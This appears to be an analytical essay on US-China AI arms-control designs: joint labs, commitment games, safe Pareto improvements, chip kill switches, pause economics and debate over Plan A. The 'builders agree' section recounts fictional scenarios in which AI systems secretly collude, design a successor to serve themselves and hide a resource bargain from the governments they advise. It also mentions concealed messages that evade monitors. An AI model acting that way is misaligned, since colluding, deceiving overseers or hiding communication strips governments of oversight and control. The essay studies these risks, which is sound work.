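Governments could also build advanced AI together. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because a country that gave up advanced AI would also give up its medical and economic benefits. They contrast this with giving up missiles, which frees money for something more useful.

A model, unlike a missile, costs almost nothing to copy. The leading country could end the race at any time by giving its best model to the other. The trouble is that it could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib's answer is a joint laboratory that is the best in the world, so that each country knows it has the best model available. It would have four main features:

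- It would combine a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.
- Both governments would direct their AI investment to it, and it would recruit the best researchers from both.
- It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version.
- The two countries would divide the computing power for running models roughly equally.

This would lower the payoff from racing alone, since a country that secretly pulled ahead would face a rival only slightly behind. If it lowered the payoff enough, the Prisoner's Dilemma would become a trust dilemma. Goldstein and Salib add that a laboratory without a rival close behind could spend more time on safety.

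But a shared project would still depend on a form of the promise they found hard to believe. As with open research, each country would have to be sure that the other had no secret laboratory using what it learned from the shared work. Drawing most of the talent and chips into a single project would at least make such a laboratory harder to build. The two national versions are another weak point, because a country that adapts its copy in private can add secret instructions. The rivals would then have to inspect each other's models again.

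### When one builder is more skilled

Building an agent or inspector together protects both sides only if each can recognise what the other is doing. The arbiter's designers could trust each other's work because they had similar abilities. If one side is better at designing chips or training models, it may be able to plant a flaw that the other won't find, even with access to every file.

The weaker side has some defences. Each government could train its own inspector on the same data, and the sealed environment could approve a record only if both inspectors approved it. As with two secure processors in one device, this arrangement would protect better against false approval than against sabotage.

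The weaker side could also insist on a model that both countries had copied years before the talks, for the same reason that Kütt and Glaser chose an old processor for their warhead detector. An old model is easier to fool, however, so this works better for simple questions about honest-looking records than for detecting a clever deception.

### When the builders agree with each other

Governments would probably have AI systems do much of the design work. Each government would expect its own system to catch any trick by the other's, which assumes that the two systems have different aims. If both systems share an aim that neither government has, they have no reason to report each other. Employers face a similar problem when they pay one worker to report on another's effort, because the two may agree on a false report and share the reward.

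In one ending of AI 2027, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, American and Chinese AI systems propose to design a common successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve humanity as a whole, but they design it to serve the two of them.

In a later scenario, three AI systems design Consensus-1 to enforce an arms control treaty. They also build in a private bargain that gives half the resources of space to the Chinese system, a quarter to a rogue American system, and a quarter to a third system that is loyal to the United States. The loyal system tells the White House about the bargain, but the other two tell the governments they advise only about the treaty.

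These stories show that joint construction relies on the two builders not cheating together, though they are not evidence that AI systems would behave as the stories describe. Builders who distrust each other can prevent either one from cheating alone, but they offer no protection if they collude.

Governments could make this harder by confining the builders' messages to a channel that people from both countries can read, having unrelated models review the work, and keeping the final design small enough for human engineers to check line by line. The first precaution is weaker if the builders can hide messages in ordinary text, and the second if the reviewers share the builders' aims. A small design is the most reliable of the three. It is practical for a sealed inspector's rules and outer software, but not for the weights of a large model or for a system meant to govern how the world uses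 AI.

### Power in one place

How much harm a shared system could do depends on what it controls. An inspector that answers one question and then loses its memory can give a wrong answer, but it cannot seize anything. In the later scenario, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips and the new chips can run nothing else, so nobody could overrule it if its designers had made a mistake.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could allow an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years if the leading powers gave it the means to defend itself. Such an institution may appeal to people who want a permanent peace, but it would also preserve any error or injustice in its founding text.

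The two governments could keep the ability to withdraw. The system's authority could expire each year unless both renewed it, and either government could also have its own switch to turn the system off. A government could use its switch just before it cheated. But if the other side could see that the system was off, it would no longer be bound either, and the first government would gain only whatever lead it could build before its rival responded.

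## Threats, hasty commitments and unfair bargains

Any device that makes a government's promises believable can make its threats believable too. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that conditional commitments help cooperation because they can carry exact promises or threats. The Prisoner's Dilemma partly hides this problem, since mutual restraint is the obvious goal. When two rivals could settle on several deals, each can use its commitments to push for the one it prefers.

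### The advantage of committing first

Suppose A and B both want a treaty that limits AI computing power, but each wants the larger share of what the treaty allows. Each can insist on the larger share or yield. Game theorists call this *Chicken*, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The payoffs below come from a version in Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*.

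| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A insists** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

If both yield, they share equally. If both insist, the talks collapse and they race without limits. If A can show B that it will insist whatever happens, B does best to yield, because it then gets 1 point instead of −9. A gets the other five of the six points available. The usual example is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. If A is a government, it could do the same by publishing a one-line program that always insists before B has chosen its own program, and B would lose because it can read A's code.

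The danger is that both sides commit before either sees what the other has done. If A thinks B will insist with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 5 − 14*p* from insisting and 3 − 2*p* from yielding, so insisting is better for A whenever *p* is below one-sixth. If each side thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will insist, each expects 3.6 from insisting and 2.8 from yielding, so both insist and both get −9.

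DupocBot's refusal to be exploited would not solve this problem. A side can protect itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma by answering racing with racing, which gets it 0 instead of −1, but it loses ten points in Chicken if it answers insistence with insistence.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI systems might compete to commit first. He considers agents that judge every action only by its expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a believable threat, however unfair, and makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in. Each agent therefore has an incentive to bind itself before it learns that another has done so. An agent that works out its rival's commitment before making its own has in effect moved second, even if it commits at an earlier time, so it has a reason to commit before it has thought very much.

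In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems, A and B, each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but they define bullying differently. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the share given by the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could hope for. If they have 100 units of computing power to divide, and A can use all of it but B can use at most 50, the Nash solution gives each side 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33. If each side adopts the standard that favours it, their demands add up to about 117, so each considers the other a bully and they fight.

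Kokotajlo argues that even if capable systems foresee this problem, the pressure to commit early may lead them to bind themselves while they are less wise than they will later become. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but he argues that people cannot easily bind themselves to lifelong revenge, whereas software could do so by changing its own code. A bad reputation may also deter an AI system less if its threats are devastating enough.

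*CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verification takes time, both may do so before either learns of the other's commitment. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two turned out to conflict. But a rival that knew about this promise could exploit it by demanding more, so each system may prefer a demand it cannot withdraw.

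In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an AI system could resist such pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, which left the more modest claim that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

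The worry about commitment races rests on argument rather than observed examples, and Kokotajlo himself was not certain that the problem is a big one. It seems least pressing for governments whose negotiators meet for months and can compare drafts. It would be more serious if governments let software make binding commitments faster than officials could read them. A compulsory waiting period before any commitment took effect would help, although each side might then wait to see whether the other backed down first.

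### A real automatic threat

Threats can also be harder to verify than promises, because a party that wants a rival to believe what its program will do often needs the rival to inspect it, and few people would help to verify a threat against themselves. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. The target's help is unnecessary if the threat relies on a device simple enough to understand from outside. Such devices suit destructive threats better than complicated trades.

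The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, known as Perimeter or the Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reported that on 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The launches, which looked like an ordinary test, were an exercise of a secret system for retaliating after a nuclear attack had killed the Soviet leaders. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, places the first launch at Kapustin Yar and the second at an underground silo in Kazakhstan.

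According to Blair, Soviet designers devised the system in the 1970s so that a sudden strike could not paralyse their arsenal. He wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. Other accounts describe it as only semi-automatic, so it is less certain how much a launch still depended on people.

Perimeter was weak as a threat because Moscow told outsiders little about it, and a threat cannot deter someone who doesn't know it exists. It may still have reassured Soviet leaders, who had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning if their forces would retaliate after a real attack anyway. But automation is dangerous because unusual weather and other unforeseen conditions have brought nuclear forces close to mistaken launches, and a fully automatic system would have nobody to question the alarm.

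### Too many stable bargains

The folk theorem for programs doesn't determine which deal the players reach. In this game of Chicken, each side can guarantee itself a payoff of 1, so programs can sustain equal payoffs or a deal that always gives A 5 and B 1.

The two sides can even sustain a harmful plan in which a shared lottery has both insist one time in six and otherwise yield. Each then averages (5 × 3 − 9)/6 = 1, although both would prefer the equal share. The plan is stable because if either side submitted a different program, the other's program would respond by insisting, leaving the deviator with at most 1.

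Two sensible governments would probably avoid that plan, but they would still have to choose among the good ones. Suppose someone proposes tossing a coin to decide who gets the larger share. The toss is worth 3 to each side on average. If A expects B to yield, A expects 5 without the toss and refuses it. B may likewise expect A to yield. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that each side also has a reason to claim such confidence even if it doesn't feel it. The two sides may therefore have to agree on what would happen without a deal before they can agree on one.

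### Making a clash less costly without settling who wins

A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids that question. It is a change to how a game is played that leaves every side at least as well off, however the original game would have ended. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

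| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia demands, with army | Bobbesia refrains, with army | Bobbesia demands, no army | Bobbesia refrains, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, with army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, with army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament hands the decision to a commission of experts. An army is worth having whatever the other country does, so both commissions will raise one. That leaves the four outcomes at the top left, where two demands mean war. The parliaments don't know what their commissions will do, but they can give them new instructions:

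1. Choose only between the two options without an army.
2. Treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3, as war would be.
3. Follow these instructions only if the other commission has matching ones.

To the commissions, the new game looks like the old one, so they should play it the same way. If Aliceland's commission would have won the desert in the old game, it still does, and the payoffs are still 2 and 0. The only difference is that if both commissions demand the desert, no war follows and each country really gets 1 instead of −3. For example, if each commission demands the desert one time in four, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't have to agree on those odds to accept the new game, because no outcome is worse for either of them than it was in the old one.

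The second instruction is needed because, if the countries only agreed to leave their armies at home, demanding the desert would carry no risk. Both commissions would then demand it, and each country would get 1. A country that had expected to win the whole desert, worth 2, would reject that agreement. The false value of −3 keeps both commissions as cautious as before, which preserves each side's bargaining position. The third instruction prevents either country from getting 5 by raising an army while the other has none.

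This arrangement depends on the commissions obeying instructions that both parliaments can see. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the delegates have no conflicting interests of their own. Human officials would find this hard, because they would know that no war could follow and might not fear a clash as instructed. AI delegates could in principle have the required values, but inspectors cannot yet confirm a model's values from its weights. It would be more practical for companies to tie their negotiators' pay to the altered payoffs, but this would work only if nobody secretly compensated the negotiators for a clash.

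### Promises that others can check afterwards

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, use only promises that others can check by watching what the parties do, so no one needs to look inside a delegate. In their example, melting ice has opened a sea passage between two countries. Each can send its navy to claim the disputed part or merely announce a claim. The countries go to war if both send their navies and end up with joint control if both only announce claims.

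Before acting, each country secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper. They reveal the papers at the same time, and each pair of words commits them to a lottery over real actions. The words mean nothing by themselves, so this is called a *token game*.

| Choices | Payoffs if they act directly | Average payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |
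| A chooses navy, B announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| A chooses announcement, B navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |

Each payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, which keeps the two games strategically the same. (The paper gives −5.5 for two navies, but this formula gives −4.) If A alone writes "navy", a lottery gives the whole passage to A with probability two-thirds and to B otherwise. The winner gets 8 and the loser gets −1, so A averages 5 and B averages 2. Neither country could achieve this without commitments, because each would do better to resist a claim to its own waters.

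If both write "navy", a lottery with even odds of war or joint control produces the −4. The clash has to remain bad for both countries, or they would always write "navy". But it is hard to believe that a government would start a war because of a lottery result, especially against a rival that would also prefer peace. Observers could detect a broken promise, but that doesn't give either country a reason to keep its promise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that reputation or courts could enforce the promises, so the method suits companies with a legal contract better than rival powers.

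Their 2026 paper makes such arrangements easier by adding payments. In the game of Chicken above, B might also be able to concede completely, which would give A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose this without a payment. But if the token game favored A, B could concede and A could pay it 3, leaving them with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements substantially more frequent and larger. Companies can easily pay each other, subject to competition law. States could trade money or chips, though a payment is hard to set when one side thinks its survival is at stake.

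### Programs that renegotiate

Rivals might still disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for programs that can read each other. In its example, two owners have AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, and slot 2 is the reverse. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. Each owner expects the other's program to give way, so each submits a program that always insists on its owner's favourite slot, and no meeting takes place. The programs' ability to read each other doesn't prevent this, because the owners chose them using mistaken beliefs.

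A *renegotiation program* adds a second stage:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it acts on its original plan.
2. It works out what would happen if both followed their original plans.
3. If both could do better, each program names a set of better outcomes that it would accept, which can depend on the other program.
4. If the sets overlap, an agreed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise both follow their original plans.

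DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees it at least its payoff from the efficient deal it likes least. A deal is efficient if no other would make one side better off without making the other worse off. In the meeting example this minimum is 1 each, which slot 3 provides. It is also 1 each in the game of Chicken above, much better than −9. The players don't have to agree on what is fair. A player that accepts slot 3 gives its rival no more than the rival could have had by yielding, so the rival gains nothing extra by causing a clash.

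However, a clash also no longer leaves the rival worse off than yielding. Insisting now earns 3 if the other side yields and 1 if it does not, whereas yielding earns 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises the related concern that a safety net may encourage both sides to demand more, much as insurance can encourage risk-taking. The center expects parties to accept such an arrangement only if it doesn't raise demands in this way, and how to ensure that is still an open question.

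The proof assumes that each player is certain nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. It also assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and that everyone knows what each outcome is worth to each side. Two companies could meet these conditions for a narrow automated contract. Governments could copy the idea by agreeing on a fallback before talks begin, such as keeping existing limits in place if the talks fail. But they could not prove that the fallback had not affected their opening demands.

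### Revealing a secret only to a rival that cannot exploit it

Some conflicts begin because one side cannot safely prove how strong it is. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. Country 2 has a 20% chance of winning if it is weak and an 80% chance if it is strong, so it expects 10 or 70 from war. Country 1 thinks country 2 has only a 10% chance of being strong, so it does best to offer 10, which country 2 accepts if it is weak and refuses if it is strong. If country 2 is strong, the two go to war, and country 1 expects only 10. Both would have preferred a split of, say, 25 to country 1 and 75 to country 2.

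In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, country 2 could let inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also discover its weak point, which country 1 could then attack. If such an attack would lower country 2's payoff by more than 20, inspection is not worth the risk, because even the best settlement country 1 would accept is only 20 better for country 2 than war. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in arms control.

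DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a device that reveals a country's secret only if the other country's device has a matching commitment. Both devices then carry out a settlement that fits the facts, without a sneak attack. If the commitments don't match, the device reveals nothing and punishes the other country. Such devices can sustain the folk theorem's full range of outcomes, including those that waste nothing. The earlier theorem on private information had to exclude agreements under which a side could gain by misrepresenting what it knew. Verified disclosure removes this restriction because a side can no longer fake its secret, only withhold it.

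The method removes this cause of war only if the devices control everything the recipient might do with the secret. A general who learns where the weak point is can't be made to forget it, and no government is likely to put its whole army under such a device. According to Cooper and colleagues, the version written as computer programs also assumes that the programs can see each other's randomisation probabilities, and it allows only a restricted range of policies. DiGiovanni and Clifton say the necessary abilities are beyond current systems and present their result as an upper limit on what cooperation could achieve.

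States could use an information barrier or a sealed AI inspector to show that an army is strong without revealing its weak point to any human inspector, if the two sides can agree on a measure of strength. Companies have an easier task when the secret is a method or a test result, because a contract can forbid particular uses of it and a court can award damages.

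## Whether an agreement lasts when power shifts

In a program game, nobody can change a program after submitting it, but a government can switch off its delegate, rewrite the delegate's instructions or leave the treaty. So can later governments, which never made the promise. The INF Treaty let either party withdraw on six months' notice. The United States gave notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. In 2018, the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran that a previous president had negotiated.

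An agreement is more likely to last if leaving it takes a long time or hurts the side that leaves. Suppose A and B both hold back and each gets 2 a year, as in the first section's table. If A starts to race, it gets 1 more than that for each year B keeps holding back, and 2 less for each year after B responds. Over ten years, A gains overall only if B takes more than six years and eight months to respond. But if A can win outright before B responds, it keeps getting 3 a year permanently. Whether the agreement lasts therefore depends heavily on whether one side can build a decisive lead before its rival notices and reacts. As chips accumulate and AI systems take over more research, building that lead may take less time.

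### Chips that neither side can unlock alone

The FlexHEG devices described earlier can report what a chip is doing or block forbidden work. If they only report, either side can start racing whenever it decides to. If they block, the chips follow rules that change only when the participating states jointly sign an update. A government that wanted to leave would then have to manufacture new chips without the device, which would give the others time to react.

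Blocking seems the obvious choice for rivals who fear a change of mind, but Aarne and Petrie conclude that reporting would probably be more stable. They use a simple model of two blocs that are keeping an agreement, which is worth 1 to each. If one bloc defects, the other soon finds out and both race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, which is worth 0 to both. Otherwise the first defector wins with probability *s*, which is worth *W*, or loses, which is also worth 0. Neither bloc gains by defecting if

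*W*(1 − *d*)*s* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for *W* and 10% for *d*. The agreement then holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. If *W* is 2, the limit drops to 56%. Even a bloc that was certain to win would keep the agreement if *d* were above 1 − 1/*W*, which is one-third when *W* is 1.5. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/*W*, which does not follow from its own formula.)

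Reporting keeps *s* low, because the other bloc sees the defection and is free to use its own chips to race too. If *s* is 55%, defecting is worth 0.74, less than the 1 from cooperating. Under a blocking agreement, the most likely defector is a state that has secretly learned to bypass the locks. The locks still restrict its rival's chips, and the defector can refuse to sign the update that would unlock them. If this raises *s* to 90%, defecting is worth 1.2 and the agreement fails.

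Blocking works better than reporting if even a brief violation could be decisive, because detection might come too late. With monitoring in nearly real time, the violator would have to finish the violation within hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not find particularly plausible in April 2025. Blocking also makes a sudden collapse less likely. Under a reporting agreement, both sides own large stocks of unrestricted chips and could use all of them for forbidden work on the day the agreement fails.

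The model probably makes agreements look too stable, because it assigns a value of 0 to both losing the race and catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead, the 74% limit falls to 61%. A state that is already well ahead may also refuse to join. With *W* at 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would do better outside the agreement unless it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17% or the weaker side offered it concessions.

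When states sign the rules jointly, each version has to expire, or a state could keep running an old version after everyone else had accepted stricter limits. But if chips lock when their rules expire, any state whose signature is essential can threaten to lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign new rules. To avoid this, Aarne and Petrie consider letting a smaller number of states extend the old rules. A state could then sign the stricter rules in public and secretly extend the looser ones for some of its own data centres. One possible remedy is to keep each state's signing key inside a secure chip that numbers every signature and won't sign two conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details.

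### A pause that becomes harder to enforce

A pause stops work on new AI models, but factories can keep making chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this affects an agreement between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. In the simplest version of the model, its own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month, and copying closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after

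*T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

months. Suppose copying closes 13% of the gap each month and at first contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research. The follower is then six months behind but needs about 12 months to catch up, because the less there is left to copy, the slower it goes.

Suppose both countries pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7, although the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout the pause.

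The leader has to discover the secret work within that time. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances undetected gets 3.2, and its rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes the race and both get 1. When inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of *m* a month, their chance of finding the work within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating does not pay if

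3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5,

which requires at least a 32% chance of discovery. With 12 months to look, inspectors need to be good enough to find a secret project in about 31 months on average. With less time, they have to be better, and that costs more. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27*m*. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* cannot exceed 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months for a 32% chance of success. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of the pause, and from then on the agreement costs more than it is worth.

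| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to resume work | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader could also break out faster as chips accumulate | 12.4 |
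| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

Equal rivals fare worst because copying slows as the gap closes, so the follower no longer relies on it. Even equal rivals could begin an agreement if monitoring cost half as much. Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries are willing to spend more on monitoring.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The shrinking window is better supported because it follows from continued chip production during a pause and appears in every variant that starts with any time to respond. The 32% standard is lower than most governments would accept. It would deter a rival that calculates as the model assumes, but a rival that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In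 the example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes on schedule after 36 months and is still first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

The agreement also depends on the leader being willing to resume a dangerous race if the follower cheats. Fear of catastrophe gives rivals a reason to make an agreement, but it can also stop them from punishing whoever breaks it. Gan's example gives a race a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. With the risks from the scenario on which Gan based the model, the chance is 80% for a race started at the beginning of the pause, and the leader would rather tolerate cheating than resume the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, and the threat to resume is believable from month 6.1, but by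 month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. In a milder version, in which a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately.

### Plan A

The scenario behind those risk figures is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research. They let AI improve under joint supervision until the mid-2030s, pause when it is about as capable as the best human experts, and build superintelligence in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The pause would last about five years, much longer than the agreement survives in any of Gan's examples.

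Besides the open research described in an earlier section, Plan A requires each country to declare its data centres and let the other inspect them. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two countries would find the chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would use sales records to find many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

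According to Alexander, the project calculates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% could still build an AI capable of giving it a decisive advantage, but only after more than a decade. Arms control agreements also tend to lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended its participation. Alexander concludes that the United States and China should aim to finish what they need the agreement for within a decade or two.

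Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, defended it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July. He argued that anyone who thinks a small secret cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's huge data centres to get there in months. If progress instead needs enormous computing power, governments can control it by controlling chips. This is a good argument that hidden clusters are no reason to prefer an unregulated race. It is less reassuring about the agreement itself, because a much more efficient method discovered ten years into it could make a small cluster dangerous.

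According to the podcast's summary, the first verification equipment would cost under $10 billion, and later equipment would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. The summary also reports that the authors estimate a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports a range of 3–15% for individual authors. Friedman also reports that the authors' own analysis gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

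The authors therefore planned for a collapse. If a country was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and then held back until 2033, Kokotajlo said, its additional chips might let it finish in a month. Plan A would prevent this by destroying the data centres built since the agreement, in either of two ways:

- **Kill switches.** American chips stop working unless they keep receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips need one from the United States.
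- **Sites in third countries.** The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, for example, and China builds its own in Canada. Each rival could then seize or destroy the other's chips without attacking its home territory.

Kokotajlo recommends using both the switches and physical control, because hackers might defeat the switches and governments may find physical control easier to trust. He expects staff about to lose a data centre to destroy their own chips to keep them from the enemy. The plan's term for the arrangement is "mutually assured compute destruction".

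### Whether anyone would destroy the chips

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence works against the plan. Fear of retaliation keeps a nuclear power from attacking its rival, but under Plan A it would discourage a government from punishing a violation. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own to retaliation.

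China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. In Plan A's projections for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's AI computing power and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in storage beyond its rival's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. The United States owns 80% of these stored chips and China owns 8%. Destroying all the other chips would therefore increase the American advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and the United States would do the same to China. By then, chip factories and robots would make up most of both countries' physical economies.

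A government that decided not to do this would face a faster race than the one the plan was meant to prevent. Forethought starts from the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an AI takeoff about five times as fast. Computing power grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year without the deal would last two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a violation could become decisive within hours under one of the field's most detailed plans, which Aarne and Petrie had thought implausible. Even perfect detection might then come too late to stop the violator.

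The interviewer attributed this objection to Tom Davidson. Kokotajlo agreed that the loss would be huge, but said it should be, because otherwise governments would destroy each other's chips over trade disputes. He said a government that expected a rival's project to destroy or subjugate it would accept the loss. He conceded that the United States might announce that it could build superintelligence safely, and that other countries might not be frightened enough to stop it. In that case, he argued, the danger would probably be fairly low, and several years of slower, more open research would still have helped.

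This reply relies on governments judging the danger correctly. Kokotajlo said his greatest worry was that regulators would approve something dangerous. Even with a reliable switch, a government that wrongly believes a project is safe will not destroy anything to stop it.

Governments might also use the switch for the wrong reasons. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A says a lot about destroying chips and very little about settling disagreements before then. In one of the plan's examples, American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether a new way for AI models to learn is too dangerous, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until China gives in. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that China might one day depend less on AI chips than the United States does, and could then gain by destroying everyone's. Experts would also dispute whether an AI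 project was dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

A co-author of the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose and would gladly adopt a better system for settling disputes. The co-author thought even the loose version would improve on the present situation. That may be true, but a state has to decide whether to give a rival power over its economy before it knows how disputes will end.

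Friedman warns that deliberately exposed data centres could encourage a first strike. Nuclear submarines make deterrence stable because they can survive an attack and retaliate. Exposed data centres could not do this, so a government that expected to lose its own might seize or sabotage its rival's during a false alarm. To remove human hesitation, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but nobody could question a mistaken alarm, as in a fully automatic version of the Soviet Perimeter system.

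### Limiting chips instead of software

Forethought's alternative is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. If the agreement failed, the two sides would have about as much computing power as before, and new factories take a long time to build. In Gan's model, too, catch-up time shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. Forethought adds that governments could start this way and allow more chips later, but persuading them to destroy chips they had already built would be very hard.

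Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative plan" but gave reasons for preferring his own. An algorithm, unlike a data centre, can't be destroyed once it exists. He suspects new kinds of AI are riskier than more or larger copies of a familiar kind. Safe methods, such as having a model reason in readable text instead of a more efficient form that people can't follow, may also need much more computing power. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, as Forethought acknowledges.

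The choice depends partly on how likely the agreement is to fail. Extra chips help safety research while the agreement lasts but become dangerous as soon as it ends. If the 48% estimate is about right, the argument for limiting chips first looks stronger.

### Who gains while the agreement lasts

Friedman's main criticism is that monitoring can show that a state has broken an agreement but cannot give it a reason to stay in as the balance of power changes. Plan A offers China access to American research and time to catch up, which might persuade China to sign but lead Washington to refuse. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a large American lead as containment. Friedman also doubts that Congress, the courts and private owners would let a president reorganise the industry in about three years, or that the Communist Party would accept radical openness about military research.

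In reply to the essay on dispute settlement, a Plan A author wrote that the side that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal than the side in the lead. If so, the two countries may rarely want one at the same time. Forethought worries that if they do agree and the deal then fails with no chips destroyed, China would have caught up in algorithms and nearly in computing power, and might win the race that followed.

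Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can take back, along with notice periods and domestic laws that can survive a change of leaders. Such an agreement slows AI much less, but neither side risks its economy on it. Kokotajlo has moved partway toward this view, telling 80,000 Hours that the plan should perhaps have begun with American regulation and turned to China afterwards.

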